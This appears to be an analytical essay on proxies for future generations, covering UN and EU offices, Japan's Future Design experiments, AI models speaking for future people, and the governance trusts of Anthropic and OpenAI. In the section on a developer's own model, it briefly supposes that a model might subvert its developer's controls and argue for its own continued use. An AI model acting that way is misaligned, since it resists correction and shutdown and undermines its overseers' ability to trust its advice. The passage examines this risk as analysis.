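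Digital technology received more support in the same budget process. In 2021 the UN had appointed a technology envoy, whose office received about $5.3 million in voluntary contributions by November 2024, mostly from the EU and a private foundation. The United Nations' *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (2024) records that the UN's budget advisers recommended paying for six of the office's posts from the regular budget but opposed ten new ones. The estimates they reviewed set aside $3.3 million for the Digital Compact in 2025 but listed no separate sum for the Declaration.

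The technology office had the advantage of existing staff and donors. SOIF wants philanthropists to pay for the future generations envoy, which might help start the post in the same way. But the envoy would then depend on donors, who may have their own views about which long-run dangers matter. A donor with money in AI companies would be an especially awkward choice.

In the meantime, the UN has planned a network of officials responsible for future generations in its agencies, and Jamaica and the Netherlands have convened a group of states to promote the Declaration. Tilbury, a former Commissioner for Future Generations in Gibraltar, thinks this less visible work may prove as important as an envoy. She does not identify a decision that either group has changed. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, and his successor may not want an envoy.

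### Why states resisted

A shortage of money helps explain the refusal in 2025, but it explains less about 1992 and 2012, when sovereignty probably mattered more. At Rio+20, the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, wanted states rather than the UN or non-state groups in the "driving seat" on sustainable development, according to Global Issues' *The Future We Wanted* (2012).

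This was a general position and not a stated objection to the High Commissioner, but it applies to an office that would have examined projects and perhaps heard complaints from campaigners. It applies much less to the later envoy, since United Nations University concedes that an envoy could not force states to do anything or directly influence the budget. Some governments may have feared that an adviser would gradually gain more authority, and others may have doubted that another adviser would be useful.

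### The claims of people who are poor now

A government that cannot provide clean water or schools may reasonably ask why it should make sacrifices for people not yet born. The request is even harder to accept from countries that grew rich without making such sacrifices.

The dispute over money at Rio+20 gave poorer countries good reason to suspect that rich countries would cite future generations to restrict poorer countries' growth but would not pay for an alternative. Poorer countries had asked rich countries for more than $30 billion a year from 2013 to 2017, and $100 billion a year after that, to pay for sustainable development. Third World Network, a campaign organisation based in Malaysia, reports that the United States, Japan, Canada and others would not commit new funds, and the developing countries dropped the request.

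One version of the objection does not depend on anyone's motives. If economies keep growing, most people in 2100 will be richer than a poor family is today. Asking that family to give something up for people in 2100 would mean asking the poor to give to the rich. The family's needs are also certain, whereas nobody knows exactly what people in 2100 will need.

Pearce answers with the legal scholar Edith Brown Weiss's argument that measures to reduce inequality today are often consistent with fairness to later generations. Schools and clean water clearly help both present and future people. But other measures may create conflicts between the two, and a special office isn't needed to settle cases where everyone benefits.

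Another reply is that most future people will be born in developing countries, as Yusuf, Mueller-Kaler and Lozano-Jaramillo (2025) point out in *Governing AI for the Future of Humanity*, a Stimson Center brief. An international proxy would therefore speak largely for the descendants of people in poorer countries. This weakens the suspicion that concern for future generations is a rich country's cause, but it does not show that people living in poorer countries today should bear the burden.

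The argument from growth is strongest when a proxy asks poor people to save money or leave resources in the ground. It is weaker when wealth cannot repair the harm. People in 2100 may be much richer than people today, but that would not compensate them for permanently losing control of their government. A trustee who concentrates on preventing lock-in can therefore answer the objection better than one who asks for general sacrifices.

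Even then, someone has to bear the losses. A ban on publishing the weights of powerful models might prevent an irreversible harm, but it would also take free models away from hospitals and small firms that cannot afford the alternatives. Rich governments and AI companies could offset much of this loss by providing cheap access to safer models. If they refused, poorer countries would have the same grievance as at Rio+20.

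### Europe's commissioner

In 2024, Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, created the post of Commissioner for Intergenerational Fairness, Youth, Culture and Sport and gave it to Glenn Micallef of Malta. The Commission proposes EU laws, so Micallef can argue against a measure while colleagues are still drafting it. Israel's commissioner had no right to intervene that early. However, Micallef is one of 27 commissioners, and he also covers three other subjects.

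He is probably not a proxy in Rose's sense. When he began work on a strategy in February 2025, he spoke of protecting generations "that are living together in our society", according to Agence Europe's *Combining the experience of senior members with the creativity of young members*. The European Commission's *Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness* (2026), published in March, does include people not yet born, but many of its measures concern young people's opportunities, contact between age groups and conditions in old age.

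A panel of 150 citizens from across the EU made 24 recommendations for the strategy. The panel also wanted an independent Council for Intergenerational Fairness with two chambers, according to the Foundation for the Rights of Future Generations' *The EU Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness* (2026). The Commission left the council out of the strategy. This proposal was the most likely to create a real proxy for future generations, because the council could have criticised the Commission from outside.

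The strategy creates no legal obligations, though the Foundation notes that such documents often lead to laws later. Tilbury compares the EU favourably with the UN because within 18 months the EU produced a strategy, a named commissioner and a way to hold the Commission accountable. But the Commission will be held accountable through a progress report, due in early 2028, that it will write about itself. The Good Lobby (2026), a campaign group, calls the EU's approach so far "rather symbolic and aspirational".

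### A test for the young

The Commission will continue its Youth Check, in which officials examine how the main initiatives in its work programme might affect young people. Tilbury says the strategy adds this check to the EU's formal rules for preparing laws, but in the strategy itself the Commission promises only to continue applying it.

The strategy adds no separate test for effects on people not yet born. It praises eight member states for assessing effects on youth or future generations, but at least five of those assessments concern children or young people. A Youth Check could identify the risk that AI will take entry-level jobs, but would be much less likely to identify a harm that begins after today's young people have died.

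Ordinary impact assessments can look further ahead, and the Commission also uses strategic foresight, the systematic study of possible futures. The Foundation says both have had limited practical influence. The Commission also plans to support a Futures Balance Tool, still in development with the UN, which would use AI to analyse the long-term effects of policy. Natale (2026), in *Europe is finally thinking about the future*, warns that a tool built on today's assumptions would only formalise Europe's habit of regulating technologies too late. She wants it to look for plausible developments that officials have overlooked.

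### AI in the European strategy

The EU has little control over pensions, housing or most taxes, as the Foundation points out, but it has substantial authority over digital technology. AI is therefore one of the areas where a commissioner for intergenerational fairness could achieve most. The strategy discusses AI mainly in terms of skills, access and economic opportunity. Natale objects that this neglects the question of who should make technological choices that later generations cannot undo.

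The strategy's most specific step on AI policy is a request to the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which will make recommendations on "Fair Digital Futures, AI and Digital Public Goods". Natale sees this as an opportunity to propose rules that protect future generations. But the group can only advise the Commission, which has not promised to follow its recommendations or to explain why if it rejects them.

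The Commission already has much stronger powers under the AI Act, which the strategy mentions only in a footnote. When officials evaluate a model for systemic risk, they could probably ask whether the harm would be reversible. That would bring a concern of future people into an existing procedure without a new law. But the strategy doesn't give Micallef a part in enforcing the Act.

### The UN's AI bodies

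The Global Digital Compact led to two UN bodies on AI, which the General Assembly established in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who assess research on AI's opportunities and risks but do not prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together with companies, researchers and campaigners.

Neither body appears to reserve a place for anyone who speaks for future people. The panel's experts can study long-run effects, and any government can raise them at the Dialogue, but nobody is specifically assigned to do so. The missing envoy would have been an obvious candidate for this role, since one of the envoy's tasks was to connect the Declaration to other negotiations.

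Yusuf and colleagues noticed this gap in March 2025, before the panel existed. They observed that nobody had tried to reconcile the Pact's two annexes, and they proposed two ways to do so. The first is a Global AI Foresight Network, in which governments, businesses and researchers would exchange ideas about where AI is heading. It would complement the scientific panel by considering possible futures as well as existing evidence.

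Backcasting, one of their suggested methods, would suit a trustee for future people. Participants start with an outcome and work backwards to the decisions that would produce or prevent it. For example, they could start with a world in which one government or company permanently controls AI and ask which present choices would make that harder to avoid. But the network would have no power to obtain companies' documents or require anyone to respond to its findings. Finland's Committee for the Future has used similar methods for decades, with little direct effect on legislation.

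The second and more ambitious proposal, an Earth Stewardship Initiative, would turn the UN's Trusteeship Council into a forum for protecting the global commons and public goods, including AI. The council has been inactive since the last trust territory became independent in 1994. The forum would describe the long-term consequences of different decisions and send its conclusions to the UN and the G20. Giving the council this new purpose would probably require an amendment to the UN Charter, and all five permanent members of the Security Council would have to ratify it. States that would not fund an envoy seem unlikely to agree to such an amendment.

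Yusuf and colleagues describe AI as a public good, freely available to anyone with an internet connection, but a company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse access to anyone. Only models with published weights come close to fitting that description. An international forum for AI would therefore need authority over companies as well as the co-operation of states, and the brief does not explain where that authority would come from. The Foresight Network is easier to set up because it needs no such authority. It could also prepare questions about irreversible harm for the 2028 review of the Declaration, or for the talks on Britain's proposed Manchester Compact, where governments would be making decisions.

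## Japan's Future Design: living people who argue as future people

Future Design is a decision-making method in which some participants speak as people living decades from now and negotiate with others who speak for the present. Nakagawa's handbook *Praxis of Future Design* (2024) traces the idea to 2012, when the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo was at Osaka University. A town council or a company can try it without creating a permanent office or changing the law.

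In *Future Design*, Saijo (2020) argues that markets and elections leave future people out and get living people into the habit of short-term thinking. He believes that most people could feel happier for giving something up to benefit later generations, a capacity he calls "futurability". Speaking as an imaginary future person is supposed to bring out this capacity. Saijo wants to change what decision-makers themselves prefer, whereas the commissioners in Israel and Wales put pressure on them from outside.

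### A game with 3,600 yen

Yoshio Kamijo, Saijo and colleagues first tested the method in 2014 on 210 students at Kochi University of Technology. The students formed chains of three-person groups, with each group in a chain playing a successive generation. Each group had ten minutes to decide.

1. The first group chose between 3,600 yen (Option A) and 2,700 yen (Option B), and agreed how to divide the money.
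2. If it took Option A, both options shrank by 900 yen for the next group, which had to choose between 2,700 and 1,800. If it took Option B, the next group faced the original choice.
3. Later groups could see what earlier ones had chosen but could not reward or punish them.

A group that chose option A therefore gained 900 yen and cost every later group 900 yen. With five groups to follow, the first group's extra 900 yen would cost the others 4,500 yen in total.

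In seven of the twelve chains, one member of each group, the "imaginary future member", had to negotiate on behalf of the later groups. This person's pay still came from the present group's money, so they earned less if they argued successfully for the later groups. Of the 35 groups with an imaginary future member, 21 (60 per cent) chose Option B, compared with 7 of the 25 groups without one (28 per cent).

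In groups with an imaginary future person, 54 per cent of the ordinary members also ended up favouring Option B, compared with 28 per cent of the students in groups without one. However, 10 of the 33 role-players whose final opinion the researchers could classify supported Option A, which harmed the future people they represented.

The effect is large for such a simple intervention, but there were only twelve chains, and the 60 decisions were not independent because each group saw its predecessors' choices. The experimenters also worried that Japanese students might have tried to please the professors running the session.

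The game also made future groups unusually easy to represent. Everyone knew that later groups would want more yen and exactly how much each choice would cost them. In Setälä's terms, the experiment tested a remedy for negligence. It could not show whether role-players would misrepresent future people whose interests were uncertain.

### Repeating the experiment

Researchers have since tried the method in other places and on more realistic questions. The table gives the share of groups that chose the option favouring later generations in four comparisons that Saijo reviews.

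| Participants | Choice | Without an imaginary future person | With one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in Kochi, Japan | The yen game | 28% | 60% |
| Residents of Dhaka, the capital of Bangladesh | The same kind of game | 31% | 29% |
| Residents of Bogra, a rural area of Bangladesh | The same kind of game | 74% | 86% |
| Members of the public in several parts of Japan | Share the burden of public debt now, or postpone it for at least 30 years | 72% | 88% |

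The method's failure in Dhaka is hard to explain. In Kochi it helped most in groups where at least one member was not "prosocial", meaning inclined to seek good and equal outcomes for everyone. This suggests it should work well among more selfish people. Yet it had no effect in Dhaka, where only about a fifth of participants were prosocial, far fewer than in Kochi. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the researchers measured this trait with real money in Bangladesh and without it in Japan. Even so, nobody seems to have a dependable way to predict where the method will work.

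After the result in Dhaka, the researchers tried giving the role to all three members of each group. Members first chose as if they belonged to the next generation and sent a request back to themselves, then chose again as the present generation. They settled any difference between the two choices by majority vote. Under this procedure, 85 per cent of groups chose the sustainable option. Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021), in *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, adapted the idea for people deciding alone, and it also made them more likely to choose sustainably.

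Other experiments suggest that taking the role matters more than talking or voting. In Nepal, discussion without an imaginary future person hardly changed the outcome. In a Japanese experiment, researchers gave each participant a second vote to cast for future generations, but in simulations based on those votes, support for the sustainable option rose only from 9 to 17 per cent.

Another voting experiment, which gave some participants an extra vote to cast for a child, had a more worrying result. Among those with a single vote who had previously chosen to split the money evenly with a future generation, half now voted for the option that favoured the present. They may have felt that someone else was looking after the future. If so, appointing any proxy for future generations could make everyone else more selfish.

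The most recent large test comes from Taiwan. In *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax schemes*, Kuo, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 950 responses to an online survey from late 2021. They asked a random half of the respondents to imagine travelling to Taiwan in 2050, write down what they found there, and return as representatives of future generations. These respondents were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely than the others to prefer a carbon tax to no tax.

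Because assignment was random, this is good evidence that the exercise changed people's answers. But the control group answered the tax questions without first writing about 2050. Spending several minutes imagining the air, landscape and wildlife of 2050 might have raised support for a carbon tax even without any mention of representing future people. The choice was also hypothetical, and everyone received the same NT$50 voucher whatever they answered.

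### What Yahaba proposed and adopted

Yahaba, a town in Iwate Prefecture in northern Japan, has used Future Design more than anywhere else. The national government had told municipalities to write a long-term vision for 2060, so between November 2015 and March 2016 the town held monthly workshops for four teams of five or six residents. Two teams planned as themselves, and the other two imagined they had travelled to 2060 and planned from there. According to Setälä, the imaginary future residents wore special clothing.

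The present-day teams proposed free medical care for children, shorter waiting lists for nurseries and better care for the elderly. They tended to favour policies that worked quickly and placed no burden on themselves. The teams arguing as residents of 2060 started with the problems that were most complicated and slowest to solve, treated existing rules as changeable, and looked for ways to use the area's natural and aesthetic assets. But their proposals were not obviously better, because nursery places also help people who will be alive in 2060, and it is easier to plan ambitiously when nobody has to pay yet.

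In early 2017, 26 residents recruited from a random sample of 1,000 discussed public buildings and municipal housing. They spoke first as themselves, then as residents of 2060, and finally from whichever viewpoint they preferred. Their proposals included leaving future generations room to decide for themselves, which is close to Thompson's democratic trusteeship.

The clearest decision was about water rates. Residents who took part in Future Design workshops in 2017 proposed raising their own rates, and the next year the town collected 6 per cent more, with little opposition. Supporters of the method often cite this case because the residents agreed to pay for pipes that will mostly serve other people.

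But the town had been running ordinary workshops on water since 2008. Ritsuji Yoshioka, a Yahaba official, described them in a 2019 article for the Japan Economic Foundation. Participants began by asking for lower prices. After visiting purification plants, tasting water and studying the condition of the pipes, they recommended adding 200 yen to the bill as a reserve for the future, before anyone had asked them to imagine themselves as future people.

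So Future Design did not persuade these residents to accept higher prices in the first place. Yoshioka claims a more limited benefit. The extra 200 yen would have replaced only a few hundred metres of pipe. The residents who imagined living in 2060 discussed how to pay for replacing pipes on a 70-year cycle, and also brought up maintaining the roads above them. Their discussion was clearly broader in scope, although the same people had by then spent longer studying the subject.

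The mayor declared Yahaba a "Future Design Town" in 2018, and the town opened a Future Strategy Office in April 2019. Osaka University researchers report that the town also used the method in 2019 to prepare its comprehensive plan, the main document guiding its administration. Hardy writes in *What Happens When a Town Governs From the Future?* that citizens who have become "Future Designers" now make over 80 per cent of the town's policies. She gives no source for the figure, and it is unclear what counts as making a policy. The office and the plan are better evidence that the method has lasted in Yahaba, at least as an official procedure.

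### Whether the change lasts

Six months after the first workshops, researchers interviewed several of the residents who had played future people. They said they had enjoyed the role, felt no conflict between it and their ordinary point of view, and now thought that way in daily life. Saijo treats this as evidence of a robust effect. It is encouraging, but it comes from a few volunteers talking to researchers who had developed the method, and it does not show how the volunteers later voted or spent their money.

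Hardy reports that one of the people interviewed, a resident named Mikiko, at first saw nothing wrong with the town. She reconsidered after a woman about twenty years younger said she was dissatisfied with life there. This living person's complaint seems to have influenced Mikiko at least as much as the imaginary trip to 2060. Her experience fits Setälä's view that role-playing should take place within the citizens' deliberation she favours. Setälä also suggests including several representatives of future people and letting them confer separately first.

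### Larger stakes

Little of this evidence comes from decisions that were expensive for the people making them. In Kochi, choosing the sustainable option cost each student about 300 yen ($3), and respondents in Taiwan gave up nothing. Kuo and colleagues also list a study in which imagining future generations did not make people more willing to donate to environmental organisations. The main exception is Yahaba, where water rates rose by 6 per cent.

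A company deciding whether to release a product worth billions of dollars would have more at stake than these groups, and it would also have competitors. No other player could take the 900 yen that a Kochi group left behind, but a rival may win the customers that a cautious company gives up. In *Imaginary future generations*, Timilsina, Nakagawa and colleagues (2021) studied discussions in the game and found that some players held back because they feared later groups would waste their sacrifice, a risk the researchers called "unsucceeded goodwill". An AI company could similarly worry that a competitor would make its restraint pointless.

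The role-players would also remain employees, so a manager speaking for people in 2060 would still have a salary, shares and a superior. The Kochi students had far less to lose, yet almost a third of those playing future people ended up supporting the option that paid the present group more.

The method may still help people in companies who would accept a modest cost but had not thought about the long run, and it could reveal a cheap way to keep an option open. Saijo listed a planning project with an association of company executives in Kochi among those under way in 2020. But when a company already understands the harm and expects to profit from it, a role-playing exercise seems unlikely to change the decision. The company could also advertise the exercise as proof that it had listened.

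### Letting AI play the part

If a student can speak for future people after a few minutes of instruction, perhaps an AI system can too. In *Could AI Speak on Behalf of Future Humans?*, published in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Scheuermann and Aristidou (2024) propose using generative AI to present the views of groups that cannot attend a meeting, including future generations and the natural environment. They call its contributions "AI Voice". They distinguish a right to voice from a right to decide, which gives four possible roles.

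| | No right to voice | Right to voice |
|---|---|---|
| **No right to decide** | Facilitator: draws up an agenda that reserves time for future people's concerns | Consultant: analyses the evidence and gives advice, which people may reject |
| **Right to decide** | Optimiser: distributes money according to goals that people have set | Collaborator: makes proposals, argues for them and votes |

An AI consultant could only speak, while an AI collaborator would have more authority than the public offices in Israel, Hungary or Wales, none of which could vote on the final decision. Scheuermann and Aristidou accept that giving AI a right to decide raises difficult questions about moral and legal responsibility. They want experts and affected groups to decide which rights a system gets, and they ask for openness about its training data and better education for its users.

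The practical case for the consultant is reasonable. Yahaba's first workshops took about five months, but a company may start using a new model internally within days. An AI system could read the same papers as the directors, attend every meeting and describe how a decision might look from several different futures. Unlike the Kochi role-players, it would not take a share of the proceeds. Saijo also doubts that ordinary citizens can become imaginary future people without effort, and researchers found that curious and logical people do it better than others.

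Researchers have explored similar uses of AI for living people. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, discuss projects that use language models to represent individuals by predicting their judgements. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) considers investors in funds, whose asset managers usually vote on their behalf with little input from them. In both cases, the person being represented can read the AI representative's proposed statements and correct them.

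Future people cannot do this, so nobody can measure how well a model represents them. A researcher could train a model only on text from before 1980, ask it to speak for people in 2020, and compare its answers with what those people think. This would be a useful test of foresight over one period, but it would not show that a current model can speak for people in 2075, especially if AI has changed their lives and opinions by then.

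Without such a check, the model's answers depend on text written by living and dead people and on choices its developer and user make today. Scheuermann and Aristidou acknowledge that most generative AI stays close to patterns in its data and imitates human speech without understanding the experience behind it. A user who tells the model that people in 2075 are rich and healthy will probably hear that they are grateful for rapid progress. Telling it that they live under permanent surveillance will produce the opposite answer, which could sound just as authentic.

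The residents of Yahaba were also guessing about the future from the present, but they differed in age and experience, they argued with each other, and their neighbours could ask them why they held their views. A thousand copies of one model would not provide the same variety. Even models from different companies may agree mainly because they learned from much the same text.

Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, add that the setting in which people decide helps shape their preferences, so a poll or a model rarely captures preferences that already existed. They favour using AI to explore what a group might agree on, but warn against letting it enable binding decisions. Their point about preferences applies even more strongly to people who have not yet faced the decision.

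Giving the role to an AI model might also lose what made Future Design work. In Kochi, the presence of a fellow student in that role changed the other members' minds, and in the later experiments people changed their choices when they took the role themselves. Directors who read a model's statement on behalf of 2075 have not had to imagine that future themselves. They might find the statement easier to ignore than a colleague, or feel that it had considered the future for them, as the voters with a single vote may have done.

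### When the developer's own model speaks

The conflict of interest is clearest when an AI company makes decisions about its own models. Suppose its directors are considering whether to publish the weights of their newest model, and they ask that model to speak for people in 2075. The company trained the model, wrote its instructions and chose which safety findings to show it. If the directors dislike the answer, they can reword the question and ask again.

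Even an honest company that believes rapid progress in AI will benefit humanity may train that belief into its model without noticing. The model would then attribute the same belief to future people, and the directors would mistake this for independent support for their own view.

The problem is worse if the directors are deciding whether to retrain the model, withdraw it or let it help build its successor. A model that tried to subvert its developer's controls, the behaviour Apollo Research is looking for at OpenAI, could argue for its own continued use in the name of people in 2075. The directors would struggle to tell this from a sincere attempt to represent those people.

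Using a competitor's model would replace one commercial interest with another, since the competitor might gain from a delay. An outside body could do better by running several models and publishing its instructions with every answer. The company could not then choose the wording or discard unwelcome replies, but developers would still have influenced the models through training.

People can still use a model's output without accepting that it represents anyone. An engineer can check an objection that nobody could recall the weights once they were published, but has no way to check a claim that people in 2075 would consent to their release. An AI system is therefore more useful for finding objections that the directors have missed than for reporting what future people want.

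## Anthropic and OpenAI: bodies that guard a company's mission

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and the OpenAI Foundation can both appoint directors, which none of Rose's 25 proxies could do. Directors can ignore a colleague or an AI system that speaks for people in 2075, but they have more reason to listen to a body that can replace them.

Each body guards its company's mission. Anthropic's is to build and look after advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run. OpenAI's is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most work as well as people, benefits all of humanity. Humanity presumably includes people not yet born, but neither mission specifies what to do when their interests conflict with those of living people. Neither body has to give future people's interests any particular weight, and neither is a proxy on Rose's definition,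 which excludes company bodies.

### A stockholder with no stake in the profits

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it argued that directors tend to put stockholders' financial interests first because, under company law, only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. Members of the public whom a company's AI might harm have none of these powers.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. But the public cannot dismiss directors who balance these interests badly. Anthropic therefore created a stockholder meant to protect the mission without gaining from the profits.

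This stockholder is a purpose trust, which is run to achieve a stated purpose and not for named beneficiaries. It holds Class T stock, a special class that lets its trustees elect and remove some of the directors. A purpose trust suits people who do not exist yet, because nobody has to identify them, but it also leaves no beneficiary to complain if the trustees neglect their job. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the trust's lawyers and published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that the trust could be enforced by Anthropic itself or by groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. The trustees are supposed to restrain these same parties.

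The trustees do not run the company. Anthropic had to publish its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise the board and management, and they receive advance notice of certain actions. Examples from the company's charter include transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a forum post by loops (2026).

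Suppose Anthropic's managers planned to hand a copy of a very capable model to another company, and the trustees thought this too dangerous. They could respond in stages:

1. Anthropic notifies them of the plan.
2. They tell the board and management what worries them, though nobody has to follow their advice.
3. If that fails, they remove directors they have elected and choose new ones.
4. The new directors, with a majority of the votes, order the managers to stop or replace the chief executive.

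The third stage would be slow, because the trustees would have to find up to four people willing to join a board during a dispute. With only a few days' notice, the other company might have the model before the new directors met.

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can block important decisions. If loops has read the charter correctly, the trustees have a right to be notified but no veto, so they would have to block decisions through their directors.

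### Trustees who choose their successors

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. They included Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The trustees have chosen new members since then.

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes the procedure for appointing trustees in the final prospectus. The existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, after notifying the board's Nominating and Governance Committee. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. When Anthropic announced an earlier appointment, it said the trustees choose "in consultation with" the company.

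Because the trustees choose their own successors, investors and governments can't pack the trust. By contrast, ministers appoint and fund the Welsh commissioner, whose office reviews their work. But the trustees may choose people who share their blind spots, and nobody outside can vote them out. The short terms also let the trustees drop a colleague each year for dissent as easily as for laziness.

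Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the only one of the original five trustees who remains. The others in late 2026 were Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The membership supports his view, since none of the four became known for work on AI safety. Still, a central banker may understand better than most how institutions resist pressure for quick results.

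Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Stubbs mentioned being a grandfather when he explained why he wanted to help. Having grandchildren is a reason to care about the next generation or two, but no trustee has the job of speaking for later generations.

The trustees hold no shares in Anthropic, as Anthropic (2026) emphasised when Bernanke joined in July, but the prospect of a job at the company may still influence them. In August the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that this prospect affected anything he did as a trustee, but a waiting period would remove the doubt. Israel's law imposed a similar restriction by requiring candidates for commissioner to stay out of party politics for two years.

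### A majority that lasted about a month

Anthropic promised in 2023 that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. The trust was slow to use its rights. It appointed its first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, in May 2024, and its second, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, a year later, which gave it two of the five directors. According to Longterm Wiki, the phase-in under an earlier charter ended in November 2024, which suggests that the trustees could have chosen a third director more than a year before they did.

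The board then grew to seven. Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors and an official in the first Trump administration, joined in February 2026 (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board*, 2026). Anthropic's announcement did not mention the trust, but loops infers by elimination that the trustees appointed him. In April Anthropic announced that the trustees had appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

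Trust-appointed directors now held four of the seven seats, more than a year before the deadline. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston reviewed whether Anthropic had kept its promise and answered "Kinda". Kreps resigned in May, and the trustees had not replaced him by early October.

With that seat empty, the trust's directors had three votes and the other directors had three. The chief executive could break a tie as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If the trust's directors had voted to postpone a release and the other three had voted to go ahead, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, would have decided. The trustees had the right to a majority, and loops urged them to fill the seat, which would have given them one.

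The public offering, which Anthropic (2026) completed on 20 November, changed who elects the other directors.

| Who elects | Early October 2026 | After the public offering |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stockholders | Two directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei | Three directors, in a vote that the founders control |
| Earlier investors | One director, Yasmin Razavi | No separate seat |
| The trust | Four directors, with one seat vacant | Four directors, one of whom needs additional approval |

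The final prospectus also reports a vacancy, which Zinner clarifies is one of the five trustee positions, not a seat on the board. When the board is full, the trust's directors can outvote the rest by four to three. But if the trustees could not get the required approval for their fourth choice and the seat stayed empty, the board could split evenly again.

The empty trustee position has a similar effect one level up. If the four trustees split two to two, they lack the majority they need to appoint a fifth.

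### Who can overrule the trust

In 2023 Anthropic called the trust an experiment and described "failsafe" provisions for changing it. The trustees could agree on a change with either the board or the other stockholders. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, said that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust. Anthropic had not published the trust agreement, so outsiders could not tell how hard that would be. Without accusing Anthropic of sabotaging the trust, the post argued that the agreement could easily leave it weak by accident, because a body meant to resist people with enormous sums at stake is difficult to design.

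When Anthropic announced the trust, it explained that it wanted the arrangement to be hard to undo, but that such an unusual design was unlikely to be right the first time. It therefore made the supermajority required for changes grow as the trust gained power. According to Longterm Wiki, one earlier version of the charter could require 85 per cent of the votes for a change without the trustees. Another route depended on the holders of 75 per cent of the founders' voting stock.

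This is a sensible reason for a failsafe, though not for keeping the agreement secret. A public body's powers are usually set out in a statute that anyone can read, which is how critics knew what Shoham and Fülöp could do. By October 2026 the charter contained no way for other stockholders to override the trust without the trust's consent, so loops concluded that any such mechanism must be in the unpublished trust agreement. A separate voting agreement, also unpublished, might have limited whom the trustees could choose.

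As the public offering approached, critics worried more about new investors. Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, reported a warning that Wall Street could veto Anthropic's safety mission. The share structure described in the S-1 largely rules this out. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share that carries 50.1 per cent of the general vote, and issuing more stock cannot dilute it. Public shareholders divide the other 49.9 per cent. Amazon and Google, which together own more than a quarter of the company, hold shares that normally carry no vote.

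The founders are now more likely than the investors to oppose the trust. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as letting them overrule it if Anthropic's employees side with them. Employees receive their own class of stock, Class E, which carries votes on only a few matters. Before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the employees' votes as tie-breaking. The founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth in Anthropic, and many employees joined because of its mission, so they may be safer judges than investors. But they also make the decisions that the trustees are meant to check.

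The balance will shift if the founders leave. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that their share lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after the founders' share lapses. Outlasting the founders is a good feature in a body concerned with the long term, but they could stay for decades, and the decisions hardest to reverse may come well before they leave.

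### What the trust has changed

There is little public record of what the trust does beyond choosing directors. Under its 2024 safety policy, Anthropic consulted the trustees on changes to the policy and gave them its reports on a model's abilities and safeguards before releasing the model. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) also ends with a commentary by the trustees. The company intends to publish the report every year, which gives the trustees a regular opportunity to criticise the company in public.

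The trust is not publicly known to have changed any decision about training, using or releasing a model. When Amodei postponed a training run in November, he announced it as the company's own choice. The trustees' private advice may have mattered more than outsiders can see, as Shoham claimed about his private threats to delay bills. But Shoham described a case in which the government dropped a specific plan, and the trustees have not described a similar case.

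Anthropic said in 2023 that it wanted the trust to leave ordinary business alone and concentrate on extreme events and long-range issues, so the trust wouldn't be expected to intervene often. A lack of interventions could mean that it has had no reason to act, or that it would not act when it should.

### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI provides the best evidence about the power to appoint. In November 2023 a nonprofit's board controlled the company, and its directors owed their duty to the mission, not to investors. On 17 November four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The other two directors were Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, who resigned the same day.

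The board had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, but it could not make anyone work for a new chief executive. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any staff who followed them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Late on 21 November the board agreed to take him back. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him gave up their seats.

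Employees revolted partly because the crisis put in doubt a planned sale of some of their shares, at a price that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion. Many of them also trusted Altman, and the board had given them almost no explanation for removing him. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the affair and found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him.

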